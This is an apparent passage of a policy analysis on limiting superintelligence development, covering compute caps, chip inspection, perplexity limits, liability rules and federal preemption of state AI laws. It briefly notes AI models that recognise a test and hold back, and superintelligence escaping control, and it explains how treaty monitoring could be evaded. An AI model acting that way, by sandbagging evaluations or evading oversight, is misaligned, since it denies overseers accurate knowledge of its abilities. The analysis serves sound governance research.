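The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and his colleagues published a full draft of an international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence while letting people keep using current, safe applications of AI. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher's talk on an early version of the agreement, starts from the premise that superintelligence built anywhere on Earth would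 threaten everyone.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance and accept monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of an existing model. Without this limit, a country could use reinforcement learning to keep improving a model trained before the agreement.

Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 operations, just under the main limit. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, that would cost about $700,000, so the limit would restrict many companies and universities that have never worked near the frontier.

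Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed looser caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit training to 10^27 operations and the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the combined top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 10^15 operations a second each. The speed cap limits heavy computing during use, which laws based on training alone do not cover.

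Comparing these limits with the largest training runs of 2026 requires a projection. If the size of the largest run has kept growing 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3 in February 2025, it would have reached about 7 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

| Limit | Operations | Against Grok-3 (2025) | Against a projected 2026 run |
|---|---|---|---|
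| MIRI draft, ban on training | 10^24 | 460 times smaller | About 7,000 times smaller |
| Sanders–Casar, pause | 10^25 | 46 times smaller | About 700 times smaller |
| Aguirre, cap on training | 10^27 | About twice as large | About 7 times smaller |

When Aguirre published his cap, it would have blocked the next generation of models but not existing ones. If this projection is right, the largest developers have since exceeded it, so adopting it now would ban training at a scale they have already reached. The cap in the MIRI draft was meant from the start to be well below the frontier, which leaves a margin for better algorithms and for cheating.

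### How inspectors would check

To verify compliance, governments could start by tracking new advanced chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make them. The MIRI draft would require countries to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move the chips to declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars, so the rule would not affect gaming computers or most small offices.

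The size of the permitted cluster fits the training limit fairly well. Sixteen chips at full speed perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they would reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in about a week and 10^24 in about two years, or somewhat longer in practice. Someone could try to evade the limit by linking a thousand small clusters over the internet. The draft counts networked chips as one cluster, but inspectors could enforce that rule only if they found the network.

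Inspectors must then find out what the registered chips are doing, since the same hardware can serve a chatbot to customers or train a new model. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in use. The developer would later hand over a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of that training to check whether the fingerprints matched. A fingerprint that matched no declared training run would be evidence of a secret one.

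Low caps are much harder to enforce through random inspections. Suppose a country has a million registered H100s, and someone hides a 90-day training run among them. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 129,000 chips, and inspectors who checked 17 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding one of them. A run of 10^24 would occupy only about 129 chips, and inspectors would have to check nearly 18,000 for the same chance. Enforcing the MIRI draft's cap would therefore require continuous monitoring or far more inspectors than enforcing Aguirre's.

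Aguirre would build some of the enforcement into chips, which would stop working in large clusters unless they regularly received a cryptographic authorization. This would reduce the need for inspectors, but the chips that companies already own lack the feature, and whoever held the keys would become a major target for spies.

### What better algorithms do to a cap

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving about every eight months, a fixed cap will allow increasingly capable models. At that rate, a model trained at Aguirre's limit would match one from the projected 2026 run in less than two years, while a model trained at MIRI's limit would take about 13 halvings, or eight and a half years.

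The MIRI draft tries to slow algorithmic progress by having parties ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The treaty's technical body could also lower the limits on training as methods improve. Counting chips won't tell inspectors whether someone has worked out a better training algorithm on a whiteboard, so the draft also relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

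Existing models offer another way around a cap on training. People could keep using them, and a developer could train a small student model on their answers. The low figure from Pistillo and Villalobos is that a student needs a tenth of its teacher's compute. Even at that figure, a single student trained within the MIRI limit would fall far short of a 2026 model, though one trained within Aguirre's limit might come close.

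Lowering the limit also brings more ordinary computing under control. A ban at 10^22 operations would affect graduate students. Scher and his colleagues think their design could hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they concede that advances in AI or in training methods could make it less effective. A cap probably can't last for generations, which is a reason to use the delay to solve the safety problem.

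### The objections

Superintelligence is hard to define, and proposals to ban it use different definitions. The 2025 statement's introduction describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Sanders–Casar text requires only better-than-human performance on most such tasks. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, uses a third definition that includes long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket's summary. SiliconANGLE confused the terms, reporting the 2025 statement as a call to suspend artificial general intelligence, a much lower level of ability.

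A criminal law needs more precise wording than a petition, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't tell people what it forbids. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of a typical adult or of the best expert in each field. Today's models beat a typical adult at many written tasks, so the choice between these meanings might determine whether the law bans an existing product.

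Compute caps avoid this problem because a threshold of 10^24 is unambiguous, but they also forbid many harmless models. Aguirre also offers a definition based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them and would prohibit systems that have a high degree of all three. A court would find that easier to apply than "most domains", although developers and regulators could still argue about how much autonomy counts as high.

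The day before the bill's release, President Trump said at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers this objection by pointing to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. "I think we can do that again now," he told Cappelletti.

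Reagan's example supports the MIRI draft more than it supports Sanders's bill. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles bound both the United States and the Soviet Union and let each inspect the other's sites. Sanders's bill would pause American work immediately and direct the new department to seek agreements with other countries afterward. If the best Chinese models are only months behind, a year's pause could cost the United States its lead before any talks had finished. Sanders could fairly reply that the lead is worth little if the country that holds it can't control what it builds, but this would persuade only people who already expect superintelligence to escape control.

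A middle course would be to pass the pause but have it start only if China accepts inspections. Rep. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would at least test whether the two governments can verify anything together.

Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), objected on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would forgo medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he also hopes for medical breakthroughs.

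Castro's objection holds for the pause but is weaker against the ban. Under the ban, a company could still cure diseases with specialized AI that falls well short of superintelligence. The pause depends only on the amount of computing, so it would also stop a biology model trained with 10^25 operations. Exempting narrow scientific models would answer much of his objection, if the department could distinguish them from general models labeled as scientific.

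The proposals would also give governments a lot of power. A department that grants and withdraws charters could favor friendly companies, a risk critics also see in emergency orders. The MIRI draft goes further. It would restrict what scientists may study and let members act against a country that was about to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could disable that country's data centers, so a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers.

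Scher and his colleagues accept intrusive measures because they believe the alternative may be human extinction. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Aguirre argues that superintelligence would absorb power rather than give it to its builders, so even a government that won the race would not keep control. His argument is strongest against people who oppose a cap to preserve human freedom. But it doesn't show that officials would use their new powers only for the treaty's purpose. Both designs would be safer with independent courts and an expiry date.

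Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that getting this right required a more measured approach. He has called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

### The developers' alternative

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that laboratories would agree on the limits and could pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

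Like the 2025 statement, their plan makes progress conditional on safety, but it splits the decision into many small steps, leaves the agreement to the laboratories, and has no equivalent of the statement's requirement for public buy-in. Small steps let people learn something from each one. The danger is that every step looks minor compared with the last, and that a laboratory that has just spent billions of dollars on a model will want to find its safeguards adequate.

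OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Laboratories would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had safeguards to match. Unlike training compute, this measure would reflect better algorithms, because a model that learns more from the same number of operations predicts text better.

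Perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people, however. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues had people and models guess the next piece of a text. The people did worse than even fairly small models of the time, which could not do most office work. Laboratories could use perplexity to compare models with each other, but models surpassed people on it years ago, and this meant very little.

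Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

His last and most serious point is that reinforcement learning can teach a model to find software flaws or work alone for days without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable without breaking the agreement. A developer could also easily game the limit by making its model slightly less confident in all its predictions, which raises perplexity without changing the model's first choice of any word.

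Kaplan's criticism would apply less to a limit based on what models can do, such as how long they can work unsupervised or how well they can hack. But such a limit would bring back the difficulties of testing, including models that recognize a test and developers that don't try very hard. Perplexity and compute are attractive largely because anyone with access to the model or the chip records can calculate them. Laboratories could more easily dispute a measure that tracked the danger more closely.

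## Penalties, liability and the place of state law

The limits Altman and Brockman propose would depend on an agreement among laboratories, so a laboratory that exceeded them would owe no fine. A law can let the government fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed, and it can let injured people sue for damages. Most frontier AI laws set fines and leave damages to older state law, so it matters a good deal how much state law Congress overrides.

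### What a 30-day breach would cost

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, most breaches would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. A top-tier company that went 30 days without hiring the required independent verification organization (IVO) would owe at most $30 million. Disobeying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully disobeyed one could also go to prison for up to 10 years, half the longest sentence in the Sanders–Casar bill. Operating without registering would cost only $10,000 a day.

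For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue that commits one violation lasting 30 days, the fines compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Fine | Most it could owe | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million or $3 million | 0.01% or 0.03% |
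| Great American AI Act draft | Up to $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.3% |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $30 million | 0.3% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Up to $10 million per violation per day | $300 million | 3% |
| S. 2938 | At least $1 million a day | No stated maximum; at least $30 million | At least 0.3% |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million | 3% |

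California and New York don't multiply their main fines by the day, so the table treats the 30 days as one breach.

This company takes in about $27 million a day, so its sales would cover California's maximum fine in less than an hour and the FRONTIER Act's usual maximum in a little over a day. The EU's maximum equals 11 days of sales and rises with revenue. If annual revenue rose to $100 billion, the EU's maximum would be $3 billion, while the FRONTIER Act's usual maximum would still be $30 million.

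The FRONTIER Act lets the government ask for an injunction as well as a fine, while SB 53's section on penalties provides only for fines. A fine of $1 million a day won't persuade a company to hold back a model that earns $5 million a day in profit, but an injunction might, because a company that ignores one is in contempt of court and a judge can keep raising the penalty until it obeys.

### Who can bring a case

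In California, only the attorney general can collect SB 53's fines, and New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the enforcement rules in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical. In Europe, the Commission itself has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

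The FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General sue, along with any state attorney general who has signed up to receive companies' reports. Only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order. If the US Attorney General sues first, the states can't sue the same company over the same violations while that case is open. If a state sues first and the federal government follows, the court has to put the state's case on hold. A federal official who was friendly with a developer could therefore file a mild case and settle it cheaply, and the states might never get to pursue their own cases.

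None of these laws lets an injured person collect damages because a developer broke its safety duties. The FRONTIER Act creates one narrow right to sue, against an IVO for willful misconduct. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Great American AI Act draft would have let employees recover twice their lost pay, with interest, if they suffered retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law.

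Fines go to the government in any case. A family that loses someone in an AI-assisted attack has to use general liability law.

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury. Causation is difficult to prove when a criminal misused the model, because the developer will blame the criminal. Courts generally reject that defense if the developer should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. A published safety plan could help the victim, since a plan that lists bioweapons as a risk is good evidence that the developer foresaw that risk.

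Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Strict liability changes which products a company will sell. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution worth its cost, and its model still causes $300 million a year in expected harm to outsiders while earning $200 million in profit. The developer would pay for none of that harm under negligence law and would keep selling, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $100 million a year. It would then have to improve the model or withdraw it.

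But a developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its model either. If the same model were worth $1 billion more to its users than they paid for it, withdrawing it would leave society worse off. Strict liability is easiest to defend for the most serious dangers, where the people at risk never chose to use the product.

Lawmakers have begun moving toward stricter liability for AI, mainly through product law. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised directive that makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. The AI LEAD Act, which US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective products.

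### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability for advanced AI. Because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, he proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages when a small accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one. Courts could award these damages only after someone had been harmed, because they can't award damages without a plaintiff.

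Suppose a fault in a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and also a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that does $10 million in damage. If the smaller accident happens, the court would add $100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion to the ordinary $10 million in damages. The developer would then pay $100 million on average for the catastrophic risk, and would have to consider that risk before release.

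The main obstacle is constitutional. The extra damages in this example are 100 times the ordinary ones, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the actual harm will survive. The Court has also let judges consider the harm that a defendant's conduct was likely to cause, so the idea has some chance. In practice, a jury would also have to decide whether the probability was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, which changes the award tenfold, and no expert could settle that with today's evidence.

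The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a natural test case. It caused modest direct damage, but a court could ask what a more capable model might have done after the same failure.

### Compulsory insurance and its limits

Yoshua Bengio has argued in interviews that governments should require AI companies to carry liability insurance. He reasons that an insurer is more likely than the developer to estimate the developer's risk honestly, because an insurer that overestimates the risk charges too much and loses the customer to a competitor, while one that underestimates it loses money when victims sue. A developer with weak security would also have to pay more for its cover.

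Insurance also sets money aside for victims before a disaster happens. A developer worth $100 billion that caused a $1 trillion disaster could pay at most 10% of the damages, and probably much less, because its value would collapse along with its reputation. Its shareholders can't lose more than their $100 billion, so a 1% chance of the disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion to them but $10 billion to society.

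But insurers also have limited funds. The entire American property and casualty industry has roughly $1 trillion in spare capital, so a disaster costing that much would use up all of it. Compulsory cover for American nuclear power totals around $16 billion. Operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and they all pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost roughly ten times that total. Liability claims would also be impossible after a disaster that killed most of humanity, because there would be no courts to hear them.

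Insurers also usually set prices from past losses, and AI catastrophes have no such record. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The competitive pressure Bengio describes would still work on insurers, but slowly, since one that badly underestimated a rare risk could collect premiums for decades before finding out. Compulsory insurance seems most useful for harms like a $5 billion cyberattack, which are large enough to ruin victims but small enough for an insurer to pay.

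### The Illinois fight over a liability shield

By contrast, Illinois considered a bill in 2026, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The protection would have extended to harms involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. To qualify, a developer must have published a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but the bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

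Suppose a developer called Elm skips a cheap test of its safety filters that all its competitors run. An attacker gets past the filters and uses the model to shut down a hospital network, and 120 patients die. The families have a reasonable case under ordinary negligence law because Elm skipped a cheap, standard precaution. SB 3444 would have required them to prove recklessness, which usually means that a company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. The families would probably have lost if nobody at Elm had thought about the test.

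If 90 patients had died and the damage had been less than $1 billion, the shield would not have applied. The families could then have sued for negligence as usual, leaving Elm with less legal protection than if its mistake had killed more people.

OpenAI backed SB 3444, telling WIRED that its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and supported another bill, SB 3261, which combined safety and child-protection plans with incident reports. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so SB 3444 set "the bar very low". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

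A better argument for a shield than OpenAI's is that a company at risk of losing everything in one lawsuit may find no insurer and no investors. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents for this reason. But it also made nuclear operators pay into a fund for victims and stopped them from using many of the usual defenses, while SB 3444 offered victims nothing in return.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported (IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line*). The state House approved the bill unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety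 Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026)).

OpenAI's federal plan, published in June, calls for liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan states this as a single principle but explains in much more detail how it would override state law. A principle without a standard of care or a rule on causation would leave Elm's victims about where they are now.

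### Four designs for state law

Federal law can override state law, an effect called preemption. The recent federal proposals do it in four ways.

The Great American AI Act draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would have kept laws on the use of AI, laws that apply to everyone, and claims for negligence or defective products. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy among the general laws that would survive. Roll Call reported that the FAQ also names some laws that would not, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content.

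The list might have been much longer. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would probably consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and federal law barred the state from giving such orders. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't save a rule about training by presenting it as a condition of sale. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have blocked a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have blocked state laws on children's chatbots if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train a model.

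The July FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. It stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A state might argue that a law already in force imposes nothing "new". But the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which would make little sense if it covered only future ones.

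The clause on incident reports is also broader than the federal duties, because it covers any AI model, while the Act requires companies to report incidents only for models above 10^26 operations. Birch, the invented developer whose smaller model gives expert help with biological weapons, would not have to report the theft of its weights to the federal government, and no state could require it to. Congress could fix this by limiting the clause to frontier models.

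According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's leaked draft covers much the same three areas and leaves child safety and civil rights laws in place. Hashim notes two differences: the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model. If the federal rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state law.

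The SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to add safeguards. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also leave stronger state laws in place. A developer would have to obey both sets of rules, and a state rule would be overridden only if it conflicted with the federal one, for example by requiring a company to publish something that federal law kept secret.

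### What would be left of SB 315

Illinois's law shows the difference best because it contains all three kinds of duty that the FRONTIER Act would take over and also protects whistleblowers.

| Illinois rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | SAFE AI Act and revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Suspended for three years | Displaced | Displaced | Survives |
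| Yearly outside audit | Suspended for three years | Displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| Incident reports | Probably suspended | Displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| Whistleblower protection | Open to argument | Probably survives | Unclear | Survives |
| Ordinary negligence claims | Survive | Probably survive | Unclear | Survive |

The FRONTIER Act's July text does not protect whistleblowers, but the Illinois protection should remain, because an employee's warning is not a disclosure by the developer, an audit or a company's incident report. Negligence claims should also survive, because the Act does not displace laws that don't single out AI developers. The June draft said so explicitly, and restoring that sentence would be safer.

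Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its rules on safety plans and audits follow in a second stage, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If Congress passed the July text on March 1, 2027, Illinois could no longer enforce its incident rules from that day, but the federal government would have until August 28 to set up a way to receive reports. Companies would have until March 2028 to publish a plan and hire a compliance auditor, and the first assessments by IVOs could come a year after that.

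Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this objection when the bill came out. He said the market for private assessors would take years to set up, while the override of state law would start immediately. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

### One national rule or several

Supporters of a single national rule worry that companies would have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. If every state required its own annual $2 million audit, a developer would pay $100 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but it could bankrupt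 a startup. Conflicting rules would be worse, because a company cannot obey two states that demand opposite things.

The predicted patchwork of differing state laws has mostly not emerged so far. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that Crowell & Moring call them "essentially a national framework", and OpenAI has endorsed the arrangement, calling it "reverse federalism". Massachusetts would be the first to depart significantly from this framework, by requiring evaluations every four months.

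A stronger argument for federal law is that the federal government is better able to regulate AI. Bullock notes that SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no Illinois agency explicit power to define them. The Commerce Department has the staff and experience to write detailed rules and license assessors, and the federal government would have to handle an AI emergency anyway. In June 2026 it had to improvise, using export controls to take down Anthropic's Fable 5.

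Even so, he concluded that the Great American AI Act draft would do more harm than good as written. He called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, with rules on audits and transparency well ahead of the states'. He worried most about losing the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI's dangers become harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a good federal law that stops them from doing so could leave the country with rules written in 2026 for far more capable systems.

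His argument depends on how broadly federal law would override state law. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents that replace only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act came close to that in July, which helps explain why he praised it so highly. But it would also block stronger state rules on those three subjects, with no expiry date that would make Congress reconsider.

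State officials make a similar case. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of SB 315, told WIRED that state laws act as a testing ground and make a federal law more likely. The FRONTIER Act supports his claim, since it borrows much of its text from California. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he told reporters that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation (Capitol News Illinois).

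On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking for a strong federal minimum that states would be free to add to. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signers include Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual, so he was partly defending his own law.

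Of the four designs, a federal minimum best protects the states' freedom, but it may be the hardest to enact. The White House wants a framework that overrides state AI laws, so President Trump would have little reason to sign a bill that overrides none of them. Democrats may accept some preemption in exchange for stronger federal duties. The terms of Bullock's trade would then matter a great deal, especially an expiry date and a rule that no state duty ends before its federal replacement begins.
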